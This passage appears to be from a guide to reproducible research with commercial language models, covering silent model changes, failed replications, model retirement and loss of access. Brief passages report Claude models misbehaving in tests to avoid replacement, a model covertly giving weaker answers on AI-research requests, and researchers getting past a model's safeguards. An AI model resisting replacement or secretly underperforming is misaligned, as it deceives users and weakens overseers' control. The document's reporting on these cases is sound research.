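Angermeir and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise that, with a dated snapshot, "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Outsiders can now check such promises cheaply. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. They then compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged only jumps far outside the endpoint's usual variation. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint this way costs 14 cents a year.

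The team flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a three-month study has about a one-in-five chance of encountering one. None of the 37 was on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI itself served, which is reassuring, but zero changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 a year. Thirty-four were on open-weight models, so an open-weight model is fixed only for researchers who run their own copy. Those who rent access may see more changes than OpenAI's customers do. When the team asked four companies about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

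This method doesn't work on models that return no probabilities, such as the newer GPT and Claude families. Chauvin and colleagues later devised one that needs only text. They search for short prompts on which the model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied, so that even at a temperature of zero the reply is sometimes one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and it then gives the same word every time. If the model hasn't changed and each word appears half the time, three replies to one prompt will all match a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the chance that the replies match on every prompt is only about one in a thousand.

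Monitoring 53 endpoints this way for 23 days revealed lasting changes on eight. The hosting company Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog, where it reported redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. The study covered only cheap endpoints, so the result is weak evidence about flagship models. The method also works poorly on models whose reasoning is hidden, because the first word they generate isn't visible.

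Other researchers have tried different comparisons. *You've Changed* (2025) applies a statistical test to text samples collected at different times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a hosted model with an authentic copy on the researcher's own machine, which is possible only if the weights are public. A dishonest provider could try to recognise such tests and treat them differently, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how well several detection methods withstand such tricks.

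There are also reports of snapshots changing while keeping the same name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as an evaluator. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June with the same protocol and snapshot. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. That may be right, but a fault in the program that read the replies could also produce eight exact zeros, and this is a single case. Chauvin and colleagues had monitored the same snapshot from June to December 2025 and detected no change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports a similar drift in a Claude model whose identifier stayed the same.

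Silent changes to the big companies' snapshots therefore seem uncommon, but a researcher can't assume that none will happen during a study. A simple precaution is to send a fixed set of anchor questions at intervals and check whether the answers change more than usual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026) found that even the same version gave different answers to 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of repeated questions.

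For the medical audit, the researcher might send 200 anchor prompts twice on the first day and once a week after that. If 5 per cent of answers differ between the two first-day runs, and 15 per cent differ between the first run and a later one, the system has almost certainly changed. With short replies, each run costs about $2 on Claude Opus 5.5.

### What happened when one team reran published studies

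Angermeir and colleagues tested how many published results they could reproduce. They collected 85 articles from the 2024 ICSE and ASE conferences, two leading venues in software engineering. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and the team could run only five of those. They repeated each experiment up to 30 times, spending no more than $500 per study, and checked whether the published figures fell within the range that covered 95 per cent of their results.

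None of the five studies reproduced completely. Two did so partly and three did not. The table gives one of the scores from each.

| Task given to the model | Published score | Range on rerunning | Verdict on the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate programs from Python | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarise Java code | 16.96 | 18.95–19.63 | Not reproduced |
| Write search patterns from a description | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | Not reproduced |
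| Find security flaws in C and C++ code | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced |
| Sort the messages in a computer's log | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | Partly reproduced |

The second study may be the most worrying, even though its gap looks small, because the rerun contradicted its advice as well as its numbers. The study proposed a method for improving code summaries. On the version of GPT-3.5 that Angermeir and colleagues used, the method still helped slightly with Java but made summaries of Python and PHP worse than the baseline.

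The security study passed partly because its results vary so much. Across 30 runs of one set-up, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50 to 82 per cent. Almost any published figure would have fallen inside that range, and Angermeir and colleagues advise taking this success "with a grain of salt".

Missing or incomplete code and data were a bigger obstacle than OpenAI's changing models. Of the 85 articles, 35 shared no code or data and another 15 shared too little to be usable. Eight identified the model only by phrases such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and only 29 gave the temperature. Among the 18 that looked promising, six had missing files, six had problems with the versions of their software dependencies, and ten didn't specify the exact model version in their code. Five used models that OpenAI had deprecated, which is the only one of these obstacles specific to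 commercial models.

Even the largest gap has no clear cause. The Python translation study had named its model only as "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues chose gpt-4-0613, which may not have been the version that produced the original 79.9 per cent. They also had to build their own environment for running the translated programs, and a mismatch in the environment can make a translation fail. If the original team had saved the version name and the raw translations, someone could have run the old translations in the new environment to see whether the model caused the gap.

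The sample can't support much more than this. None of the five studies reproduced completely, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 52 per cent. The sample was also not random, because it consisted of the studies whose code ran. All five used OpenAI's models. The team reran only parts of some studies and deliberately didn't ask the original authors for help. Too few studies had fixed an exact model version for the team to test whether snapshots stay stable. The team also couldn't identify any practice that made a study more likely to reproduce. A year after the conferences, half of the articles with an ACM badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements.

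### What to record

A larger survey by Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, found similar gaps in record-keeping. It checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 for seven kinds of problem that make a study hard to reproduce, and only 13.3 per cent had none. About a third had versioning problems, such as an unnamed model version or a name like "latest". The share with versioning problems rose from 12.5 per cent in 2022 to 40.8 per cent in 2025. The exact prompt templates were missing in 199 papers.

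Siddiq and colleagues examined papers and their files but didn't rerun the experiments. They drew their most recent papers only from top conferences, so the trend is uncertain. They also counted reliance on a proprietary model as a problem in itself, so they would find a problem with even a perfectly documented audit of Claude.

Angermeir and colleagues advise researchers who use closed models to report the model identifier, API version, date of access and generation settings. They also recommend archiving the prompts and a sample of the exchanges, and including at least one open-weight model for comparison. They refer researchers to two sets of reporting guidelines, one that Baltes and colleagues published for software engineering in 2025 and one for healthcare called TRIPOD-LLM, which would suit the medical audit. Several large AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, also require authors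 to complete a reproducibility checklist.

Applied to the audit, this advice comes to seven steps.

1. Request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and check that its retirement date falls well after the study. Save the model name that comes back with each reply.
2. Record every setting, including those left at their defaults: temperature, reasoning effort, output limit, tools and the main instructions. Note whether the calls went directly to the provider or through a gateway.
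3. Save every request and reply in full, with the date and time. Keep the refusals, errors and token counts too. At about 5 kilobytes per exchange, all 60,000 take up only 300 megabytes, so there is no reason to save just a sample.
4. Send the calls in random order, with the anchor questions at intervals.
5. Put the same prompts to an open-weight model. Keep a copy of its weights and note the hardware and software that ran it.
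6. Deposit the prompts, replies and analysis code in a permanent archive such as Zenodo, with a licence and the exact version of every software library. Include one command that rebuilds the results from the saved replies, and have a colleague try it on a clean computer.
7. State in the paper which system the claim covers, and when.

The open-weight model lets a second team test its own set-up, even if the model's answers are of no interest in themselves. If that team gets the original result on the open-weight model but a different one on the closed model, the closed model has probably changed. If both results differ, the second team's program is more likely to be the cause. By the earlier estimate, 20,000 short-reply calls to a model with 70 billion weights cost about $18 on fully used rented processors. The comparison can't restore a closed model that is no longer available, and Angermeir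 and colleagues didn't test whether studies that include an open-weight model are easier to reproduce.

As the last step, the paper should report the audit's 5-point gap alongside the exact dates, the full name of the snapshot, the API and its settings, and the fact that the researcher wrote the descriptions, so that a second team knows exactly what to repeat. Michaelov and colleagues point out that even an approximate version and date help, because they tell readers when *not* to expect the same behaviour.

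### How many times to ask each question

With enough money for 10,000 calls, a researcher could ask 500 questions 20 times each or 10,000 questions once. The better choice depends on where the variation lies. Suppose there are *n* questions, or items, and the model answers each one *R* times. Then

variance of the mean = σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nR*)

Here σ_b is the standard deviation between items, or how much the model's typical answer differs from one question to another. σ_w is the standard deviation within an item, or how much the model's answers to the same question vary. Repeating the same items reduces only the second term, while adding new items reduces both.

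On a yes-or-no test, the standard deviations between items and within items are both 0.3 if the model answers "yes" about three-quarters of the time and half the variance lies between items.

| Items | Repeats of each | Total calls | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.007 |
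| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.004 |

Running each of the 500 items 20 times instead of once costs twenty times as much and cuts the standard error by barely a quarter. More repeats could not bring it below 0.013, because the differences between the items would remain. Using the same 10,000 calls to run 10,000 items once each cuts it to 0.004.

New items cost money, however, because somebody has to write them and, in a medical study, a doctor should check them. If a new item costs *k* times as much as a call, the best value comes from about (σ_w/σ_b) × √*k* repeats per item. If the standard deviations within and between items are equal, and items cost $1 each and calls one cent, that means 10 repeats. Having a program generate 10,000 items by changing the names and ages in 50 templates doesn't avoid the cost of writing new items, since the result is statistically closer to 50 items than to 10,000.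 Huang made 1.35 million calls but used at most 18 moral dilemmas for each comparison, and rightly calculated the margins of error from the number of dilemmas.

The medical audit needs more repeats than this example suggests, because it measures a difference within matched pairs. Differences in how sick the patients are affect both versions of a description and cancel out, so most of the remaining variation comes from randomness in the replies. Under the earlier assumptions, the audit's 20 repeats of 500 pairs give a margin of error of 1.6 points, whereas asking about each pair once would give 6.3. Asking once about each of 10,000 pairs would give 1.4, a small improvement that hardly justifies writing another 9,500 pairs.

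Researchers should use the pilot to estimate both standard deviations, which means asking at least some of its questions more than once. The security study that Angermeir and colleagues reran had originally included only two runs, far too few to show that precision could vary by 30 points.

Repeating a prompt word for word also can't show whether the answer depends on the wording. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, tended to answer "no" to both. A thousand repeats of either question alone would have given a precise but misleading result. In the audit, researchers could ask in half the calls whether the patient should see a doctor today, and in the other half whether the patient can safely wait until tomorrow. Spreading the repeats over several days also helps, since 20 calls in one minute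 measure only how the system behaved in that minute.

### What saved replies can and can't answer

With the full set of replies, another team can check nearly everything the first team did after the model answered. It can recalculate the gender gap, treat refusals differently, or look for replies that the program misread. If the models wrote free-form advice, the team can have doctors or a better model sort it again. All of this can be done years later without credits, even if the original model has changed or been withdrawn.

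Readers can't use an archive of saved replies to test new prompts, though. If a reviewer suspects that the gap would vanish with a normal heart tracing in the description, and the first team never tried that, the archive can't settle the question. It also can't supply more repeats of a borderline case. Readers also have to trust that the replies came from the model named in the file, because nobody can rerun a few prompts to check once the model snapshot is unavailable.

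The prime-number dispute involved both kinds of checking. Narayanan and Kapoor read the prompts and replies that Chen and colleagues had published, and saw that GPT-4 would list a number's possible factors without dividing by them. But the archive contained only primes, so they had to query the model snapshots to find out how they handled composites. They could do this in July 2023 because OpenAI still sold access to the snapshots. Michaelov and colleagues note that both GPT-3.5 snapshots are now unavailable.

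## What happens to published work when a model is retired

A team that tries to repeat the medical audit on GPT-5 after 11 December 2026 will get an error message. OpenAI announced that shutdown date on 11 June. It emails shutdown notices to customers who are actively using the model, so a researcher who finished querying GPT-5 in the spring and is now waiting for reviewers' comments may not get one.

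### From notice to retirement

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants and image models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of 60 days. Google's notice varies much more. The company gave users of Gemini 2.0 Flash 15 weeks, but Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, shows only two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon, introduced in October as Google's most capable model.

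| Model | Notice given | Retirement | Length of notice | Age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months | 40 months |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 29 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
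| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 4 weeks | 17 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 2 weeks | 2 months |

GPT-4o gets half the notice that OpenAI promises for generally available models, and OpenAI's schedule doesn't explain why. Anthropic also gives an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after its release, which is more useful for planning a study than a notice period alone. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, will stay available until at least 22 September 2027. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed in October, so Anthropic could now retire it with 60 days' notice.

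Google's Gemini API often passes requests for a retired model to a newer one, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic reject them. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at that model's prices. Rejecting them would be better for research, because a second team that sent the audit's prompts under the old name could otherwise collect 20,000 answers from the wrong model without seeing an error.

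A second team that wants to check a paper may also lose access before the first does, because it is likely to be a new user. On 18 September Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a post on Google's developer forum, a programmer reported that a newly created project couldn't use the model, although the documentation still listed its shutdown date as 16 October. On Google Cloud, Google's written policy is to block new access a month before retirement.

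Retirement dates also depend on where the researcher buys access. Amazon Bedrock and the Claude service that Google manages on its cloud follow their own schedules, so one platform may retire a Claude model while another still sells it. The post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* reports that Google Cloud listed 20 October 2026 for that model while the Gemini API listed no date.

### Why companies retire models

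Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. That is plausible, because a model's weights have to stay in the processors' memory whether or not anyone sends a query. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, the eleven processors needed to load a model with 405 billion weights would cost about $193,000 a year, even if it had only a handful of users. Companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so the figure for one of those could be much higher or lower.

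OpenAI gave a different reason in April 2026, when it announced the end of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In an email copied into the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026), it said it wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. One user replied that this was "simply not a good enough reason" to shut down models that people had spent a long time fine-tuning. Anthropic's explanation is more convincing, because OpenAI could simplify the choice by hiding old models from new users.

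### How many papers depend on retired models

The best estimate of the problem's size comes from medicine. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (September 2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues searched PubMed for research articles since 2022 that mentioned AI or language models. They had a version of GPT-4o read about 61,000 abstracts and extract the name of any existing model that the study described had applied to a biomedical task. Two people checked 50 of the results and found the extraction 96.2 per cent accurate. Most of the errors were models that GPT-4o had missed.

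The team left out names too vague to match to one model, such as "ChatGPT" and "Claude". It looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common remaining names, mainly on the companies' own pages. This left 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers, counting a paper once for each model it used. Commercial closed models accounted for 77.7 per cent of the mentions, and OpenAI's models alone for 65.7 per cent. In 41.6 per cent of mentions, the company had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years.

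Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024, announced its retirement in August 2025 and retired it that October. Of the 172 papers that used the model, 57 appeared after its retirement, so journal readers could not check those results by querying it through Anthropic's API.

Wolfrath and colleagues measured exposure to retirement. They didn't try to repeat any of the experiments or check which papers came with saved replies. In the software engineering studies discussed earlier, missing code and data stopped more attempts than retired models did. The two-year limit also makes some of the results inevitable. GPT-5 will have been on sale for only 16 months when it is retired, so every paper about it has to fall within two years of its retirement.

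The paper's abstract gives the search total as 61,077 abstracts up to March 2026, but the main text gives 65,955 up to July. The abstract is probably right, because the yearly counts in the text reach the full 8,931 by the end of March and one of the text's percentages works only with the smaller total. The text also gives 182 as the number of papers that used GPT-5, while the table lists 170. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding much.

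A more serious limitation is that the study gives all versions of a model the same retirement date. It lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as lasting until October 2026, so it counts no paper about it as published too late. But a list of shutdown dates in the forum thread shows that OpenAI withdrew the March and June 2023 snapshots in September 2024. Any paper published in 2025 that used one of those snapshots was about a model readers could no longer query.

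Most of the late-2026 retirements predicted in the study seem to have happened on time. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October as the shutdown date for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and o1. By mid-November OpenAI had removed all four from its list of upcoming shutdowns. The independent tracker endoflife.date also shows them as ended, though it may have copied the announced dates. Gemini 2.5 Pro was listed for retirement on 20 October but stayed on the Gemini API until 1 December. GPT-5 is scheduled to shut down in six days.

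GPT-4o makes the biggest difference to the exposed share. When Wolfrath and colleagues collected retirement dates in July, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini had one, so none of the roughly 1,400 mentions of the two models counted as exposed. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut both down on 14 January 2027. If all of those mentions now counted, the exposed share would rise from 41.6 to 58 per cent. The true figure is probably closer to 58 than to 41.6, because only mentions in papers published before mid-January 2025 would not count, and 72 per cent of all the mentions in the study date from 2025 or later.

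The study itself used one of these snapshots, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to read the abstracts. Wolfrath and colleagues accessed it through Microsoft's Azure, where the retirement date may differ.

### The withdrawal of Codex

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI gave researchers three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained to write programs. It had offered Codex as a free, limited beta since 2021. In an email quoted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI told customers to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it said could also do coding tasks.

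Kapoor and Narayanan objected to Codex's retirement in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They had found 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in the abstract, and thought this was an undercount. They argued that even a better replacement wouldn't help, because a researcher who failed to reproduce a paper's result on GPT-3.5 couldn't tell whether the models differed or the paper was wrong. They also thought GPT-3.5 was worse than Codex in some settings.

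OpenAI's spokesman, Logan Kilpatrick, replied that Codex had always been a limited beta, not one of the company's widely available models. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reports that after the criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers.

Researchers had to apply for this access with a form. Kapoor and Narayanan complained that OpenAI didn't say who counted as a researcher, how long approval would take or how many people it would approve. They also objected that it offered access only "for a limited period of time". The access outlasted the original deadline. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure of a Codex model on 2 June, ten weeks after the planned shutdown.

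OpenAI had a point about the beta, and its preview models carry much the same risk today. A researcher who builds a year's work on one accepts that it could disappear within weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan were too pessimistic about the ordinary models, though. They expected little reproducible research on GPT-4 because OpenAI's policy then was to maintain snapshots for only three months, but OpenAI sold access to the March 2023 snapshot for three years.

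### Keeping the weights and keeping the model available

In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* acknowledges that retirement restricts research on past models and says Anthropic hopes to make old models available again. It also gives reasons that have less to do with research. Some users are attached to particular models, some Claude models acted badly in tests to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic thinks the models might conceivably have interests of their own.

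Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights helps a second team reproduce published work only if that team can query the model, and outsiders can't query weights that are merely stored on the company's computers. Anthropic would also have to keep the software that runs the model and a record of its filters and settings, or the restored system might behave differently. The promise still matters because Anthropic couldn't restore a model after deleting its weights.

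Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it in its chat app for paying users and made it available on the API by request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to approve requests "liberally", but it doesn't promise to keep other models available in this way. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers were fond of its character. In the biomedical papers that Wolfrath and colleagues counted, Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared more than twice as often as Opus 3, but Anthropic has announced no similar arrangement for it.

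Repeating an old experiment may take some care even with access to Opus 3. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so a team repeating a study run at a temperature of zero has to request an earlier version.

OpenAI's and Google's retirement policies contain no comparable promise to preserve weights. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team. This option is more useful to a company whose product depends on an old model than to an academic with $1,000 of credits. xAI is the clearest case of a company going further than Anthropic. It published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, after newer versions had replaced it.

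### What to do when the notice arrives

Suppose the audit used Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's notice on 23 November left the researcher 60 days, including Christmas. The first job is to check the retirement date on the platform the study uses. OpenAI's API also reports shutdown dates, so a researcher can have a program check them daily instead of relying on email.

The researcher should then finish the planned calls and query the flagged pairs again. This is also the last chance to run experiments that a reviewer is likely to ask for, such as adding a normal heart tracing to the descriptions. Testing that addition on all 500 pairs takes another 20,000 calls, or about $104 in batches with short replies at Opus 5.5's prices. After 22 January, the researcher may not be able to buy these calls at any price.

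Before the old model is retired, the researcher should run it and its replacement on the same descriptions. Suppose the gender gap is 5 points on Opus 4.5 and 2 points on Opus 5.5. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the 3-point difference between them has a margin of at most about 2.3, and the two models probably do behave differently. If a second team then finds a gap of 2 points on Opus 5.5 a year later, it has confirmed the first team's work. Without the earlier comparison, the same result would look like a failed replication.

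A replacement model may not accept the settings used in the original study. Anthropic's models since Claude 4.7 reject any temperature other than the default, and Google has dropped the setting from its newer models. If the original audit ran at a temperature of zero, the researcher should repeat part of it on the old model at the default temperature for a fair comparison with the new model.

The company's recommended replacement is also not always the best one for the comparison. In August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. For GPT-4o it now suggests GPT-6 Luna, its cheap model. These suggestions are meant for customers who need their software to keep working. A researcher might do better with a model that will stay on sale for a long time, and by including the open-weight model from the original study.

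Some evidence is lost when a model is retired, so anyone who may want token probabilities from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 should collect them before 14 January. Fine-tuned versions are lost with their base model, so researchers should keep the training examples and settings. They should also download anything stored with the provider. OpenAI scheduled its saved prompts and its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

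Stanford (2024) is an example of a good archive. Its public folder for one safety test of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo contains the requests, outputs and scores for every item, about 250 megabytes in all. Stanford posted the files in June 2024, three months before OpenAI withdrew the model.

### Which claims survive

Retirement doesn't make a finding false. If the researcher saved the replies, a claim such as "Claude Opus 4.5 recommended a same-day visit 5 points more often for men in November 2026" is as well supported after retirement as before. But researchers can no longer collect more replies to strengthen the evidence. Retirement doesn't affect proofs and working programs, since people can check them without the model.

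Retiring a model does more harm to explanations, because they can no longer be tested on it. If nobody tested the idea that Opus 4.5 interpreted women's pain as anxiety before the model was retired, it will remain a guess. A broader claim, that AI models tend to give women worse advice, can still be tested on newer models, and that is probably the more important test. If the gap appears in five later models, losing access to the first hardly matters. But if it doesn't, readers won't know whether the companies fixed the problem or the first team made a mistake.

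An error in a paper about a retired model can still affect decisions about models that people use. Doctors or regulators may use the paper to decide whether to trust the next model, or a review may combine it with forty others to show how fast AI is improving. The error arguably matters little if the paper's only finding is that GPT-4 scored 80 per cent on a medical exam, because a retired model no longer advises any patients.

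### Keeping retired models open to researchers

Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require researchers to report the exact model version, and publishers to record it with the date of the queries in a searchable field. Both steps would take little effort and would show readers which papers depend on a retired model, but they wouldn't restore access to it. For work that has to remain checkable for years, such as evidence for clinical guidelines, the team recommends using open-weight models and archiving the weights alongside the paper. This is good advice where an open-weight model can answer the question, but it doesn't help researchers studying what ChatGPT tells patients.

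For closed models, the most practical proposal is research-only access, where the company keeps the weights on its own computers and loads the old model only when researchers need it. In the earlier example, loading the model for one day a month would reduce the annual cost from $193,000 to about $6,300, plus staff time.

The weakness of this approach is that the company decides who gets access, and the applicant may be trying to confirm something embarrassing about its product. The Codex arrangement had no published criteria and no end date that researchers could plan around. A better arrangement would state who qualifies, how soon the company must answer and how long access lasts. It could also cover anyone repeating a published study, since a second team needs the model as much as the first.

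Depositing the weights with a third party, such as a national computing centre, would take that decision away from the company. It would also protect against the company's collapse, which Anthropic's promise doesn't. The National Deep Inference Fabric already lets outsiders share very large open-weight models, so running such a service is feasible. Security would be harder, because a centre holding old models from several companies would attract thieves, and the weights could reveal design secrets that a company still uses in its current models. The centre might also need the company's own software and a particular kind of processor. These objections get weaker as a model ages, but the demand for replication is probably greatest in the first year or two.

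Releasing the weights would do the most for science. Other teams could run the model indefinitely and examine its activations, which they couldn't do while it was on sale. But a company can't take a release back, and people who download the weights can fine-tune away the model's safeguards. The added danger is probably small if freely available models have long overtaken the retired one. The danger is harder to judge for a model retired after 14 months, which may still be better than most open-weight models at something dangerous. A release also wouldn't include the filters and hidden instructions that shaped what customers saw, unless the company published those too.

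It therefore seems best to ask for research-only access first, and for a model's release once it is clearly obsolete. A company that gives academics credits could start with the models studied under its own grants and promise to answer queries about them for two years after each paper appears.

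## Losing access before the study is finished

A researcher can lose access to a model while others continue to use it. The company may suspend the account, stop serving the researcher's country or institution, change its terms, or withdraw the grant.

### What grantees agree to

Google keeps the most freedom to withdraw access and credits. Under its academic programme, both "will be granted and removed at Google's discretion", and the company names no grounds for removal.

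Anthropic tells applicants to AI for Science that a grant doesn't exempt them from its usage policy, even for red-teaming (attacking a model's safeguards to find weaknesses). It calls this work crucial to AI safety, but says it can't make exceptions and keep the free programme sustainable. Anthropic takes action "whenever an organization's prompt activity hits our violation rate thresholds". Its External Researcher Access Program, which exists for safety research, doesn't exempt anyone either.

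A threshold based on the rate of violations affects full-time red-teamers most, because almost every prompt they send breaks the rules. The threshold also applies to the whole organisation, and Anthropic advises large research groups to share one account, so one student's attempts to break Claude's safeguards could stop thirty colleagues from using Claude for biology.

The medical audit is much safer, though not completely safe. Suppose 10 of its 500 patients have taken an overdose, and Anthropic's filters wrongly flag those descriptions as requests for help with self-harm. The audit would produce 400 apparent violations in 20,000 calls. Anthropic gives no figure for its threshold, so the researcher can't tell whether a rate of 2 per cent is too high.

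OpenAI also binds grantees to its usage policy. Researchers who think they were suspended in error can appeal through its help centre, but OpenAI sets no deadline for its answer. Applicants must be in a country where OpenAI offers its API. A grantee who moves to a university in an unsupported country would lose the grant, because it can't move with them, and couldn't apply for another.

### Who has lost access, and why

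Few cases are public, and most of those don't name the researcher. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers.

The exception is Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors, who reported with the scientist Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds for such suspensions, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts.

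Midjourney also changed its terms to warn anyone who knowingly infringed intellectual property and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues read this as a threat to copyright research. The wording applies to infringers, but a researcher who deliberately makes the model copy a film frame, to prove that it can, might reasonably worry about being treated as one.

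Some suspensions are mistakes. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts and announced the same day that it had restored them, according to status notices copied by IsDown (2026). One student wrote in a forum post, *Account Suspension Appeal*, that days later they were still locked out of ChatGPT, where they kept their experiment notes, and had received no reply to their appeals. Nobody has verified the student's story. In August, five researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost their places in Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security researchers more permissive OpenAI models. OpenAI blamed a technical error, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. It is unclear whether all five regained access.

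Anthropic has deliberately banned other scientists. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that they had bypassed its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One had asked Claude for help with a grant application to experiment on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic didn't name the scientists or their institutions, partly because it wasn't sure of their aims. McPhillips reported for CNN in September 2026 that the company had found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days.

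Evading the regional block probably broke Anthropic's terms even if the research was harmless. The cases also come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the most notable and novel misuse the company has found, so they are weak evidence of how the company would treat a biologist who was open about sensitive work.

The largest loss of access came from a government order, not from how most users behaved. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, three days after Anthropic released it. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed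 available.

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It restored Fable on 1 July with a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. A researcher who started a coding study on 10 June and finished it in July would therefore have tested two different systems under one name. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the rules for such decisions as ad hoc, so a repeat is possible.

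None of these reports identifies anyone who lost a credit grant. Such losses may be rare, or the people affected may prefer to keep quiet, like those whose details Longpre and colleagues withheld.

### Interference and the fear of it

A company can also leave a researcher's account open but give worse answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the model's safety document disclosed that it would deliberately give weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development, without telling the user. These included requests about systems for training large models and about the design of AI chips, according to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

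*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. At that rate, they would affect 18 of the medical audit's 60,000 calls. But the affected requests were all in AI research, so anyone who measured Fable's ability in that field that day might have published a score that was far too low, and repeating the test would not have revealed the problem.

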